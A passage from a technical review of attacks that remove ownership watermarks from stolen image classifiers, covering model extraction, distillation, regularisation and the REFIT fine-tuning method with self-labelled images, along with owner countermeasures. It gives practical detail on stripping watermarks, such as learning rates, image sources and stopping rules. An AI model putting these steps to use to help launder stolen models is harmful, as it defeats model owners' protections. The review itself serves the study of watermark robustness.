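This answers two arguments from watermark designers. Guo and Potkonjak had argued that anyone with the computing power and skill to retrain a stolen model could have built their own, but they left out the cost of the labelled data. Zhang and colleagues had relied on an estimate from earlier extraction work of about 100 queries for every parameter in the model. By that estimate, copying the CIFAR-100 network, which has 460,000 parameters, would take 46 million queries, but the attack used 50,000.

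According to *SEW* (2026), a paper on strengthening watermarks, extraction is the attack that requires the least access to the model, but it still typically needs a lot of in-distribution data, and it is computationally intensive because the copy often has to be trained from scratch.

### How public the images were

Shafieinejad and colleagues describe the attacker's images as public and unlabelled. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, these images came from each benchmark's training set. The researchers split each set in half, trained the owner's model on one half and gave the attacker the other half without labels. The attacker therefore had 30,000 digits or 25,000 photographs from the same source as the owner's, in the same format and with about the same mix of classes.

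A real thief would have to find such images. People sorted the photographs in CIFAR-10 so that each shows one of ten classes, and that sorting is part of the work the attack is supposed to save. Pictures downloaded at random would be easier to collect but would probably produce a worse copy, judging by the hard-label copies in *Knockoff Nets*.

The CIFAR-100 result is even weaker evidence. Splitting that dataset would have lowered accuracy by ten points, so Shafieinejad and colleagues let the owner's and the attacker's images overlap. The owner trained on 50,000 images and the attacker made 50,000 queries. That is the size of the whole CIFAR-100 training set, so the overlap was apparently complete. A trained network gives the true label to most of the images it trained on, so the copy learned largely from true labels, which may be why it lost only 1.2 points. An attacker with different images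 would probably do worse.

These problems affect the accuracy results more than the watermark results. Training on unrelated pictures might make the copy less accurate, but most of those pictures would still look nothing like the triggers. A collection varied enough to include some pictures that resemble the triggers, such as a set of web images that includes abstract art, would be an exception, but the experiments don't cover that case.

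### Less accurate originals pass on more

Shafieinejad and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, copying the original at different stages of its training. The less accurate the original was, the more of its watermark the copy kept. This fits the argument that hard labels can reveal a watermark only through the original's mistakes.

They explain the effect with the logo watermark on MNIST. The marked images number about a tenth of the training set and all have the same label, for example "2". Roughly a tenth of the ordinary digits are also 2s, so nearly a fifth of all the training labels are "2". A half-trained network learns this imbalance and predicts "2" too often, even for ordinary digits, and a copy trained on its predictions learns to do the same.

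Such a copy may match many of the owner's secret labels because it often predicts "2", without having learned anything about the logo. Random trigger labels would prevent this.

Shafieinejad and colleagues conclude that a watermark survives only if the original model is quite inaccurate. This may overstate how reliably copying removes a watermark. VGG-16 trained on half of CIFAR-10 makes far more mistakes than LeNet on digits, and the one clear trace of a watermark in the table comes from CIFAR-10. The abstract pictures had varied labels, so a bias towards a single class is unlikely to explain that trace. With only one figure for each watermark, it is hard to tell how much of the 20% was luck.

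### Starting from the stolen weights

A thief with the weights can avoid training a new network. In the white-box attack, Shafieinejad and colleagues start from the watermarked model and first apply L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Each training step then changes a weight $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(g+2\mu w),$$

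where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. If the network needs a weight to classify ordinary images, the gradient pushes back when the weight gets too small. A weight that serves only to memorise a trigger gets no such support, because there are no triggers among the thief's images. It shrinks by a factor of $1-2\eta\mu$ at every step. If it loses 0.1% per step, about 37% of it is left after 1,000 steps.

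Real networks don't divide their weights this neatly, so the penalty also damages ordinary accuracy. Shafieinejad and colleagues apply the penalty to every layer because they don't know which layers hold the watermark. They then repair the damage by fine-tuning on images that the watermarked model has labelled. The fine-tuning set is at least ten times as large as the set used for regularisation.

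The white-box attack took 10 minutes to match the black-box copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 177 minutes for the black-box attack, and 20 to 33 minutes on CIFAR-10. Longer fine-tuning could raise the accuracy further. The white-box attack is therefore better for a thief who has the weights, if they know when to stop regularising.

In the experiments, the training program decided when to stop by measuring watermark accuracy, with 10% as the baseline. A real thief couldn't measure this without the triggers. They could regularise for longer to be safe and then spend more time on repairs, but the experiments don't show how much this would reduce the model's accuracy.

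Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest that a thief could use a detector instead. They trained ten watermarked and ten unmarked networks on a similar dataset and recorded the activity of each network's last convolutional layer as it processed ordinary test images. They then trained another network to tell the two groups apart from these recordings. In their introduction they write that this attack "fully distinguishes" watermarked models from unmarked ones, but in their results the detector was right 74% of the time on average, and between 60% and 87% depending on the datasets. Guessing would be right half the time. A thief could not rely on the detector to confirm that the watermark was gone. Training twenty accurate networks would also take labelled data and a lot of computing time, which the thief was trying to save.

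The researchers advise against using the white-box attack to clean a model that contains a malicious backdoor, because even a tiny remnant of the backdoor could be dangerous. A thief can tolerate a remnant of the watermark as long as the watermark accuracy stays below the owner's threshold.

### Distillation removes what fine-tuning leaves

Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, tested a thief who has the watermarked model's probabilities (soft labels) and 20% of the original training set with its true labels. The owner trains on the other 80%. The thief trains a somewhat smaller network from scratch on both the true labels and the probabilities, which are computed at a temperature of 5, 10 or 15.

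For triggers, Yang and colleagues generated images in which a trail of random pixels wanders out from the centre, and gave each a random label. They rescaled watermark accuracy so that zero means chance:

$$\hat A=\max\left(\frac{A-1/c}{1-1/c},\,0\right),$$

where $A$ is the ordinary watermark accuracy and $c$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, a rescaled score of 0.036 means that the model matches 13.2% of the triggers. The results below are converted back to plain matches out of 1,000.

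The watermarked networks matched all 1,000 triggers. At a temperature of 5, the copy of the MNIST model was 98.4% accurate and matched 132 triggers, and the CIFAR-10 copy was 81.6% accurate and matched 129. Students of unmarked networks were almost exactly as accurate and matched 116 triggers for MNIST and 105 for CIFAR-10.

Distillation removes nearly all of the watermark, though Yang and colleagues conclude that it removes all of it. A random guesser would match 100 triggers on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 132 matches is more than three standard deviations above that average. Some of the excess is probably luck in the choice of labels, since the unmarked network's student also scored above average on the same triggers. The excess disappeared at the two higher temperatures on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed on MNIST.

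Fine-tuning was much less effective at removing the watermark. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked networks for 25 rounds on the same 20% of the data, the networks still gave the secret answers to essentially all of the triggers. Deleting 40% of the weights before fine-tuning did no better.

Poursiami and colleagues found the same contrast in 2026 with hard labels. Their thief had a fifth of the official training set, separate from the owner's part. After they fine-tuned ordinary watermarked neural networks on these images with true labels, the networks still matched an average of 50 out of 50 triggers on MNIST and 49.7 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. New networks trained on the watermarked models' labels for the same images matched 5.0 and 5.3, which is chance level. These copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% of predictions for MNIST and 91.6%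 for Fashion-MNIST, and lost 0.9 and 3.5 points of accuracy.

Poursiami and colleagues give nearly the same explanation as Shafieinejad and colleagues, that the thief's queries reveal the boundaries between the ordinary classes but never reach the region where the triggers are. Their thief also used the benchmark's own images, so their result doesn't show how well the attack works with images from other sources. But the result makes it unlikely that the watermark was lost in 2019 only because of the particular set of triggers used.

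In both papers, the starting weights made far more difference to the watermark than the choice of labels did. (Chen and colleagues later got much better results from fine-tuning by changing how they did it.)

Yang and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the network learned the general features of the ordinary images first and memorised the watermark triggers later. They infer that the two tasks occupy largely separate parts of the network, so a student can learn to classify ordinary images without learning the triggers. The order of learning is only indirect evidence of this separation, but the distillation results also support it.

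### Ingraining the watermark in ordinary answers

If a watermark disappears because the model's ordinary answers contain no trace of it, the owner can try to add a trace to them. Yang and colleagues call their method for this *ingrain*. The owner first trains a separate network, the ingrainer, only on the triggers and their secret labels until it has memorised them. The ingrainer was not trained on real photographs, but it still returns a list of probabilities when given one, and these depend on the weights it learned from the triggers.

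The owner then trains the actual classifier to give the right class for each ordinary image while leaning slightly towards the ingrainer's answer. With cross-entropy as the loss, the classifier minimises

$$L=H\big(y,\,q(1)\big)+\gamma\,H\big(g,\,q(10)\big),$$

where $y$ is the true label, $g$ is the ingrainer's list of probabilities and $q(T)$ is the classifier's list at temperature $T$. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how strongly the classifier imitates the ingrainer. The high temperature puts more of the trace into the small probabilities, which a thief also brings out by distilling at a high temperature. The owner adds the triggers to the training set as well, so that the original itself gives all the secret answers.

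The thief's student, trained on ordinary pictures, then learns a little of the ingrainer's behaviour, including some of the trigger labels. Hinton and colleagues had seen something similar when a student learned to recognise 3s from soft labels on other digits. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 triggers and a distillation temperature of 5.

| $\gamma$ | Owner's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Triggers the copy matches |
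|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 83% | 81.6% | 129 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 79.0% | 108 |
| 1 | 81% | 77.2% | 179 |
| 2 | 79% | 75.5% | 217 |
| 4 | 76% | 73.9% | 236 |
| 8 | 71% | 72.4% | 263 |

An owner doesn't need most of the triggers to survive. At $\gamma=1$ the copy's 179 matches are more than eight standard deviations above chance, and the owner's model is only two points less accurate than it would be with an ordinary watermark. The method worked better on MNIST, where $\gamma=0.5$ made the owner's model about one point less accurate and the copy matched 306 triggers.

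The harm from raising $\gamma$ soon outweighs the benefit. At $\gamma=8$, the owner's CIFAR-10 model was twelve points less accurate than with an ordinary watermark. The thief's copy was more accurate than the owner's model, which was possible because the thief also had some true labels. Strong ingraining also made the watermark easier to remove by fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rescaled watermark accuracy was 83% at $\gamma=8$, compared with 100% for the ordinary watermark.

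Yang and colleagues tested ingrain only against thieves who distil from soft labels or modify the stolen weights. Much of the trace is in the probabilities, which a thief who trains a new network on hard labels would discard. Only the images whose predicted class ingraining had changed would still carry the trace. The falling accuracy in the table shows that there are some, but these experiments don't show whether they carry enough of the watermark to identify a copy.

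## 2019 to 2021: fine-tuning on images the model has labelled itself

Yang and colleagues found that distillation removes a watermark that fine-tuning leaves in place. Chen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can remove it too, if the thief uses a much higher learning rate. But when the thief has few labelled images, a high rate also makes the copy less accurate on ordinary pictures. To limit this loss of accuracy, Chen and colleagues had the watermarked model label pictures from other collections and mixed these into the training data. The same seven researchers presented a first paper on removing watermarks with unlabelled data at a 2019 workshop and published the full method, REFIT, in 2021.

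### Why a low learning rate leaves the watermark in place

In 2018, Adi and colleagues claimed that their watermark survives fine-tuning. They had tested it at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate at which they started training the original model. Engineers usually fine-tune at a low rate to keep most of what the network has learned. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) describes the low rate as an indirect way of doing this. The network has also learned the watermark, so a low rate tends to keep that too.

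Chen and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but varied the learning rate. They fine-tuned all layers on correctly labelled images without triggers, starting at a rate of 0.00001 and doubling it every 20 rounds (passes through the training images). The model's behaviour had hardly changed at a rate of around 0.001, reached after 140 rounds. The effect became noticeable at about 0.005, after 180 rounds, but watermark accuracy fell far enough only at a still higher rate. The pattern was similar whether they used the whole training set or a fifth of it.

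Each time the rate doubled, accuracy on ordinary images dropped and then recovered over the next 20 rounds. Watermark accuracy kept falling because the training data contained no triggers, so the network could not relearn the secret answers to them.

The network had been through nearly 200 rounds of training by the time the learning rate was high enough to matter, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the rate from the effect of training time. The rate is still the more likely cause. It doubled at every stage, so if the gradients are of similar size, the steps in each stage add up to more than those in all earlier stages combined. REFIT also starts at a high rate and usually finishes within 20 rounds.

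A thief without the triggers can't measure watermark accuracy, but can use accuracy on ordinary images to choose the learning rate. Chen and colleagues advise starting with a rate that clearly lowers this accuracy in the first few steps but still lets it recover by the end. If it doesn't recover, the rate was so high that the thief might as well have trained from scratch. The early drop shows that the weights have changed a lot, but doesn't show that the watermark is gone.

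A starting learning rate of 0.05 worked fairly well in all the experiments. The best rates ranged from 0.003 to 0.15, depending on the dataset and the watermark. A thief who can't find the best rate could choose a high one and accept a less accurate copy.

Ngo and colleagues later found that a watermark can return after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. They fine-tuned watermarked networks on new CIFAR-10 images at learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, then trained them again on the owner's original images. Neither stage included triggers. After fine-tuning at the lowest rate, the second training restored much of the watermark, in some cases up to 100%, when the triggers were noise, adversarial images or unrelated pictures. It worked less well when the triggers were images with text laid over them.

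They think the weights had stayed close to their original values, so training on the original images moved them back. Recovery was less reliable at the higher rates. They didn't test rates as high as 0.05, so their results don't show whether a watermark that REFIT has removed could return this way.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network learns a second task, it often abruptly loses its ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue that it happens because training on the second task changes weights that the first task needs.

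They demonstrated it with handwritten digits. Each task used its own random order to shuffle the pixels of every image, so each was as hard as the original but required different weights. As the network learned the second task, its accuracy on the first fell steeply and kept falling with more training.

A thief wants to remove the network's learned response to the triggers while keeping its accuracy on ordinary images. A high learning rate disrupts both, and training on the thief's labelled images restores only the accuracy, and does so incompletely when there are few images. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set, or 100 images per class, removing the watermark lowered accuracy by up to about five points. A lower learning rate would have preserved more of the accuracy, but also more of the watermark.

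### Adding self-labelled images

REFIT's main remedy is to train the network on additional ordinary images, which Chen and colleagues call augmentation with unlabelled data. The method has four steps.

1. Collect unlabelled images. In the experiments these were the unlabelled photographs in STL-10, or pictures from a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, without their labels.
2. Run each image through the watermarked model and record the predicted class as its label.
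3. Add some of these images, usually 50, to every batch of correctly labelled ones. A thief with no labelled images uses batches of 100 self-labelled ones.
4. Starting from the watermarked model's weights, train all layers at a high learning rate until accuracy on the training images stops improving. The rate shrinks by a tenth every 500 steps, so it has fallen by about half after 3,500 steps.

Training only the last layer isn't enough to remove the watermark, as the 2018 experiments had already shown. The earlier layers also help produce the secret answers, and they would stay unchanged.

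Chen and colleagues' published code loads a second copy of the watermarked model to label the images. This copy keeps its original weights, so the labels stay the same while the other copy is fine-tuned. In the 2013 pseudo-labelling method, the network being trained produced the labels, so they changed as it learned. That would be risky here because the first steps at a high learning rate damage the fine-tuned copy's predictions, and it would then be trained on labels made from those predictions.

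If the thief wants a model for a different task, the watermarked model may have the wrong classes, so the thief first fine-tunes it for the new task at a low learning rate. The resulting model can label pictures with the new classes but usually still contains the watermark. The thief uses it both as the starting point for removing the watermark and as the source of labels.

Chen and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of learning from unlabelled images. One trains the network to give consistent predictions for slightly altered versions of an image, and the other trains it to make more confident predictions. Neither brought a significant gain over simply using the predicted classes.

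### Elastic weight consolidation

REFIT can also limit how far the weights move by using elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. They compare it to attaching a spring to each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the earlier task.

The network minimises

$$L(w)=L_{\text{basic}}(w)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2,$$

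where $L_{\text{basic}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $w_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before fine-tuning, and $\kappa$ sets the overall strength of the springs. The stiffness $F_i$ of each spring is

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln f_w(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]_{w=w^*},$$

where $f_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$ for image $x$. To estimate $F_i$, the program takes an image, draws a class at random according to the network's own probabilities, and calculates how steeply the logarithm of that class's probability changes with weight $i$. It squares this slope and averages the result over many images. If the slope is always close to zero, small changes to the weight hardly affect the predictions, and the spring can be loose.

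In the shuffled-digit experiment, springs of equal stiffness slowed the forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second one properly. With stiffnesses based on $F_i$, the network learned the second task without forgetting the first.

The original method calculates $F_i$ from the earlier task's training data, which a thief doesn't have. Chen and colleagues instead use the thief's own images of the task, typically drawing 10,000 at random with replacement. This helps watermark removal because those images contain no triggers, so a weight that matters only for the watermark gets a small $F_i$ and can change freely.

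The penalty in the 2019 white-box attack pulled every weight towards zero with the same strength. Elastic weight consolidation pulls each weight towards its value in the watermarked model, and pulls hardest on the weights that matter most for ordinary images.

The springs can cause trouble at a high learning rate. If a weight is a distance $d$ from its original value, the penalty alone changes that distance in one training step to

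$$d \leftarrow (1-\eta\kappa F_i)\,d,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For one of the CIFAR-10 watermarks, the best settings were $\eta=0.03$ and $\kappa=150$. A weight with $F_i=1$ would then go from $d$ to $-3.5d$, so it would overshoot its original value and end up further away than before. Chen and colleagues prevent this by scaling the stiffnesses so that the largest is 1 and then capping them at $1/(\eta\kappa)$, which is about 0.22 in this case. At the cap, the spring returns the weight exactly to its original value in one step, and only the ordinary training loss can move it away again. The most important weights are therefore almost fixed.

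Elastic weight consolidation separates the task from the watermark only if they depend on different weights. If a weight matters to both, the method strongly penalises changes to it, which helps to keep the watermark. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much two shuffled-digit tasks relied on the same weights. Very similar tasks shared weights throughout the network, while less similar ones used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. If the same holds for watermarks, elastic weight consolidation should make abstract pictures easier to forget than relabelled photographs, which resemble ordinary training images more closely.

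The strength $\kappa$ also needs tuning, since its best values ranged from 2 to 20,000 depending on the dataset and the watermark. Self-labelling has no setting whose best value varies this widely.

### Why self-labelling preserves accuracy

Chen and colleagues say that the self-labelled images help the copy mimic the watermarked model's predictions. The gradient of the training loss shows how this might work.

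Let $p$ be the list of probabilities in the label and $q$ the copy's current probabilities, which the softmax calculates from its scores $z$. Since $\ln q_k = z_k-\ln\sum_j \exp z_j$ and the probabilities in $p$ add up to 1, the cross-entropy is

$$H(p,q)=\ln\sum_j \exp z_j-\sum_k p_k z_k.$$

Its gradient with respect to the score of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=q_i-p_i.$$

Hinton and colleagues give the same formula for any temperature $T$, with an extra factor of $1/T$. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient.

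The copy is identical to the watermarked model when fine-tuning begins, so with soft labels at a temperature of 1, $q=p$ and the gradient is zero for every class score. The loss depends on the weights only through these scores, so the gradient for every weight is also zero. A hard label gives a small gradient if the model is confident. The table shows this for a picture with three possible classes, which the watermarked model gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. In the last two rows, the first training steps have damaged the copy's prediction.

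| Copy's probabilities | Label | Gradient on the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | Soft: 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | Hard: first class | −0.10, 0.07, 0.03 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | Hard: third class | 0.90, 0.07, −0.97 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Soft: 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | −0.50, 0.28, 0.22 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Hard: first class | −0.60, 0.35, 0.25 |

The model's own hard label gives a gradient about a tenth as large as a label that contradicts the model, as in the third row. Self-labelled images therefore barely change the model at first. Once the copy's prediction has drifted, the same hard label gives a gradient about six times as large, which pushes the prediction back towards the original.

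The high learning rate can start the drift even when the gradients are small. Suppose the loss rises as $\tfrac12 h d^2$ when the weights move a distance $d$ from a minimum in some direction. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $d$ by $1-\eta h$. With a curvature $h$ of 100 and a learning rate of 0.001, the factor is 0.9 and the weights move back towards the minimum. At a rate of 0.05 the factor is −4, so each step puts the weights on the other side of the minimum, four times as far away. Even a tiny deviation then grows quickly, until the weights reach a region where the loss is less steep.

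In this account, the high learning rate moves the weights far from their original values, and training on the model's own labels restores its predictions on ordinary images. Its answers on the trigger images also change, but no image in the training data provides a gradient that would restore them. At a low learning rate the weights would barely change, and the watermark would survive however many self-labelled images the thief added.

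This explanation fits the training curves that Chen and colleagues published, in which ordinary accuracy drops and recovers while watermark accuracy keeps falling. But they didn't test it directly, and those curves come from fine-tuning on correct labels alone. The thief's labelled images came from the watermarked model's own training set, so the model probably classified most of them correctly already, and they would have produced small gradients too. With new labelled images, some of the first steps would be larger because the model would misclassify more of the images.

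In practice the gradient isn't exactly zero at the start even with soft labels, for several reasons.

- Training programs often crop or flip an image before each use. If the label comes from the original image, the copy's probabilities for the altered one will differ slightly from it.
- Many networks, including the ResNet-18 in most of these experiments, normalise the numbers passing through their layers. During training they use the average and spread of the current batch, and when making predictions they use running averages from earlier training. The same weights can therefore give different probabilities in the two modes.
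- Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, changes the network whatever the labels are.

Hard labels also produce larger gradients when the model is unsure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* that modern networks are often overconfident about irrelevant images. Pictures outside the model's classes may therefore change the model less than one would expect from how unfamiliar they are.

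Soft and hard labels gave similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the labelled images, Chen and colleagues got 91.6% with soft labels at a temperature of 1 and 91.9% with hard ones. If the initial push from hard labels were important, the gap would probably be larger. They chose hard labels partly because copies they trained on the watermarked model's scores tended to match more triggers.

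### Why wrong labels can still help

Even a meaningless label, such as "airplane" for a violin, records how the model responds to the picture. The layers that produce this label also detect edges, textures and shapes in pictures of ships and cats, so a change that ruins those detectors will probably change the label for the violin too. Training the copy to keep calling the violin an airplane therefore helps to preserve the detectors. Replacing the label with a more sensible one could do harm, because it would produce a large gradient, like the one in the third row of the table, and push the copy away from the original.

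Li and Hoiem had used the same idea to teach a network a new task without the old task's images. Before training, they recorded the old network's probabilities for every image of the new task. They trained the network to give the correct new answers while keeping its old probabilities. The method preserved much of the old accuracy, even though the new images were often a poor sample of the old task. The formula for comparing old and new probabilities made little difference.

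Another group, working independently on a nearly identical method, lost much more accuracy and concluded that the original data were necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started from networks trained on large datasets and added smaller tasks, while the other group did the reverse. REFIT's setting is closer to Li and Hoiem's, because the stolen model is already well trained and the thief keeps the same task.

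The images have to draw out enough of the model's behaviour. Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, trained student networks from scratch on the soft labels of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The table gives the students' accuracy for different kinds of image. The last column shows how evenly the classifier's predictions were spread over the ten classes, from 0 if it gave every image the same label to 1 if it used all the labels equally often.

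| Images used for training | Student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Evenness of the teacher's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 96.0% | 0.999 |
| Computer-generated patterns | 94.0% | 0.939 |
| Photographs of food | 93.2% | 0.711 |
| Plain coloured shapes | 92.1% | 0.801 |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.4% | 0.116 |

The aircraft photographs are the only outside images in the table that clearly belong to a CIFAR-10 class, but they were by far the worst training data. The teacher probably labelled almost all of them correctly, but the student could learn very little from them about how the teacher recognises cats or ships. The computer-generated patterns belonged to none of the classes, yet the teacher's predictions for them covered every class. Even a student trained on random noise was 69.2% accurate.

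Frank and Davis also altered the aircraft photographs slightly so that the teacher gave them other labels, which raised the student's accuracy to 88.1%. They compare distillation to reconstructing a signal from samples, which fails if too much of the signal goes unsampled. Variety within each class also matters. When they used the patterns without randomly altering or blending them during training, accuracy fell to 31.8%.

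Replacing soft labels with hard ones lowered the student's accuracy more with unrelated images than with familiar ones. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.7% with the computer-generated patterns but barely changed with the CIFAR-10 training images.

A lopsided set of labels could also harm a fine-tuned copy. If nearly every added picture is labelled "airplane", training on them mostly pushes the airplane score up and the others down. Lee and colleagues guarded against this when they used unlabelled web images to stop a network from forgetting old classes. They looked through up to a million images and kept an equal number for each old class, choosing those the earlier network was most confident about. They also added a larger number of random images to keep the network from becoming overconfident about irrelevant pictures. REFIT uses the outside images without any such selection.

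Fine-tuning a stolen copy probably requires less from these images than training the student models of Frank and Davis did. Those models started from random weights and had to learn every feature from the labelled images. The stolen copy's layers already work, so the images only have to keep them working while the high learning rate disrupts the watermark.

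## When the self-labelled images help: the REFIT experiments

Self-labelled images help a thief most when the thief has few correctly labelled ones. In one REFIT experiment on CIFAR-100, the thief had a fifth of the training set, correctly labelled, and adding self-labelled images raised the copy's accuracy from 68.9% to about 72%. The watermarked model was 73.8% accurate. When the thief had four fifths of the training set, the added images were about as likely to lower the copy's accuracy as to raise it.

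### The design

Chen and colleagues mostly used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. They watermarked it with each of the four kinds of trigger: ordinary images with a word stamped on them, unrelated pictures, relabelled training images, and adversarially perturbed images. Every watermarked model gave the owner's label to all of its triggers.

In most experiments, the thief wanted a model for the same task as the owner's. The owner trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or on the first 500 classes of ImageNet32, which is ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The thief had between none and 80% of the same images, correctly labelled (at most 50% for ImageNet32). In the other experiments, the thief adapted a stolen CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32 model to the ten classes of STL-10.

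To copy a CIFAR model, the thief could label either the 100,000 unlabelled photographs in STL-10 or the 1.28 million images in ImageNet32. STL-10's classes largely overlap with CIFAR-10's but barely with CIFAR-100's. To copy the ImageNet32 model, the thief labelled images from the 500 classes that the owner had not used.

All the copies ended up below the owner's decision threshold, so the results below compare only their accuracy on ordinary test images.

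In these experiments, the thief's labelled images always came from the owner's training set, except when the thief moved to STL-10. Chen and colleagues' published code, for example, takes the first 20% of the owner's set. They note that the thief's images need not come from there. A real thief's photographs might be more useful for training the copy, or might resemble the test images less.

### Few correct labels or many

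The table gives the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-100 model that had the stamped-word watermark. The original model was 73.83% accurate. The "from scratch" column is for networks trained only on the labelled images, without starting from the stolen model.

| Correctly labelled images | From scratch | Fine-tuning alone | With elastic weight consolidation | With self-labelled STL-10 images | With self-labelled ImageNet32 images |
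|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 70.75% | 68.27% |
| 10,000 | 56.72% | 68.88% | 71.80% | 71.97% | 72.06% |
| 15,000 | 62.20% | 71.05% | 72.64% | 72.98% | 72.73% |
| 20,000 | 65.42% | 71.96% | 73.20% | 73.44% | 73.39% |
| 25,000 | 68.18% | 72.58% | 73.44% | 73.72% | 73.84% |
| 40,000 | 71.71% | 74.23% | 74.77% | 75.42% | 74.09% |

The self-labelled images add about three points with 10,000 correct labels and a little over one with 25,000. A thief with no correct labels gets 70.75% by using the STL-10 photographs, which is better than fine-tuning on 10,000 correct labels and almost as good as fine-tuning on 15,000.

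With 40,000 correct labels, the STL-10 images raised accuracy by 1.2 points and the ImageNet32 images lowered it by 0.1. There are 16 such comparisons across the two CIFAR datasets, four watermarks and two image collections. The added images lowered accuracy in nine of them. The changes ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points and averaged almost exactly zero.

Fine-tuning on 40,000 correct labels removed the watermark and left every copy slightly more accurate than the watermarked model it came from, so the self-labelled images had no lost accuracy to restore. Training on these images moves the copy's predictions towards the watermarked model's, including the wrong ones, so it probably helps only while the copy is less accurate than that model.

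Differences of less than a point mean little here. Chen and colleagues repeated some of the fine-tuning to compare it with fine-pruning, an earlier attack that first deletes the neurons that ordinary images activate least. With unrelated pictures as triggers and 20,000 correct CIFAR-100 labels, the copy reached 72.16% in the repeat, compared with 70.80% in the main results. The watermarked model was also about a point more accurate in the repeat, so it was probably a different model.

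The gain from self-labelled images also depended on the watermark. With 10,000 correct CIFAR-100 labels, adding the STL-10 images gained 4.5 points for relabelled photographs, 3.1 for stamped words, 2.5 for unrelated pictures and only 0.5 for adversarial triggers. Fine-tuning alone had already done well against the adversarial triggers, reaching 71.16%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this watermark may be easier to remove. Its threshold is also 58% instead of 10%, so a copy can keep far more of the watermark and still go undetected.

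Elastic weight consolidation is an alternative that needs no extra images. It keeps the most important weights close to their original values. It did almost as well as self-labelling against the stamped-word watermark but much worse against relabelled photographs, where it reached 70.63% with 10,000 correct labels, compared with 73.48% for self-labelled STL-10 images. It added 1.4 points for unrelated pictures and 1.6 for relabelled photographs, although in theory it should have helped more with unrelated pictures, which are likely to depend on more separate weights.

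On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using both methods together gave about the same accuracy as self-labelling alone. On ImageNet32 the combination was always better, by up to 1.3 points.

### Stolen weights or random weights

Chen and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on labels predicted by the watermarked model. For the CIFAR-100 model with the stamped-word watermark, a network trained this way on STL-10 photographs, without any ground-truth labels, reached 58.07% accuracy. Fine-tuning the stolen weights with the same photographs gave 70.75%.

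The from-scratch network is in effect the product of model extraction, because a thief with black-box access could train it the same way, using only public images and the class that the watermarked model predicts for each. The gap of 12.7 points estimates how much the weights help a thief who has no labelled data. This estimate may be too high, because the copiers in *Copycat CNN* and *Knockoff Nets* started from public pretrained networks, which would probably have helped here too.

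The table also gives results for networks trained from scratch on correct labels. The extracted copy is only slightly better than the network trained on 10,000 labels (56.72%). The copy made from the stolen weights is better than the one trained on 25,000 (68.18%), though not the one trained on 40,000 (71.71%), and the thief needs no labelled images to make it.

Chen and colleagues write that training from scratch guarantees a watermark accuracy below the threshold. That is reasonable for networks trained only on correct labels, because they have no connection to the watermarked model. Networks trained on the watermarked model's labels have no such guarantee, and Shafieinejad and colleagues had found a weak trace of the watermark in one such copy. In language models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that a student can pick up a teacher's hidden preferences without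 sharing its starting weights.

On CIFAR-10, however, starting from the stolen weights was hardly any better than starting from random ones when the triggers were unrelated pictures and the thief had no correct labels.

One likely reason is that a CIFAR-10 model is easy to copy from scratch. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and STL-10 contains many pictures of most of them.

The watermark may also have been harder to remove. Ngo and colleagues suggest that unrelated triggers share few features with the images used for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning barely changes the network's predictions on them. A thief would then need to change the weights more, which would destroy more of their value. On CIFAR-10, the best starting learning rate was 0.05 to 0.15 for unrelated pictures but 0.03 for stamped words and relabelled photographs, which fits this explanation. On CIFAR-100, however, the best rates for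 unrelated pictures and stamped words covered the same range, 0.03 to 0.1. The explanation is plausible for CIFAR-10, but nobody has tested it directly.

### With no labelled images at all

Chen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100 don't support their claim that a copy made without any labelled images can come within 1% of the original's accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of such copies for three of the watermarks.

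| Task | Triggers | Original | Copy, STL-10 images | Copy, ImageNet32 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
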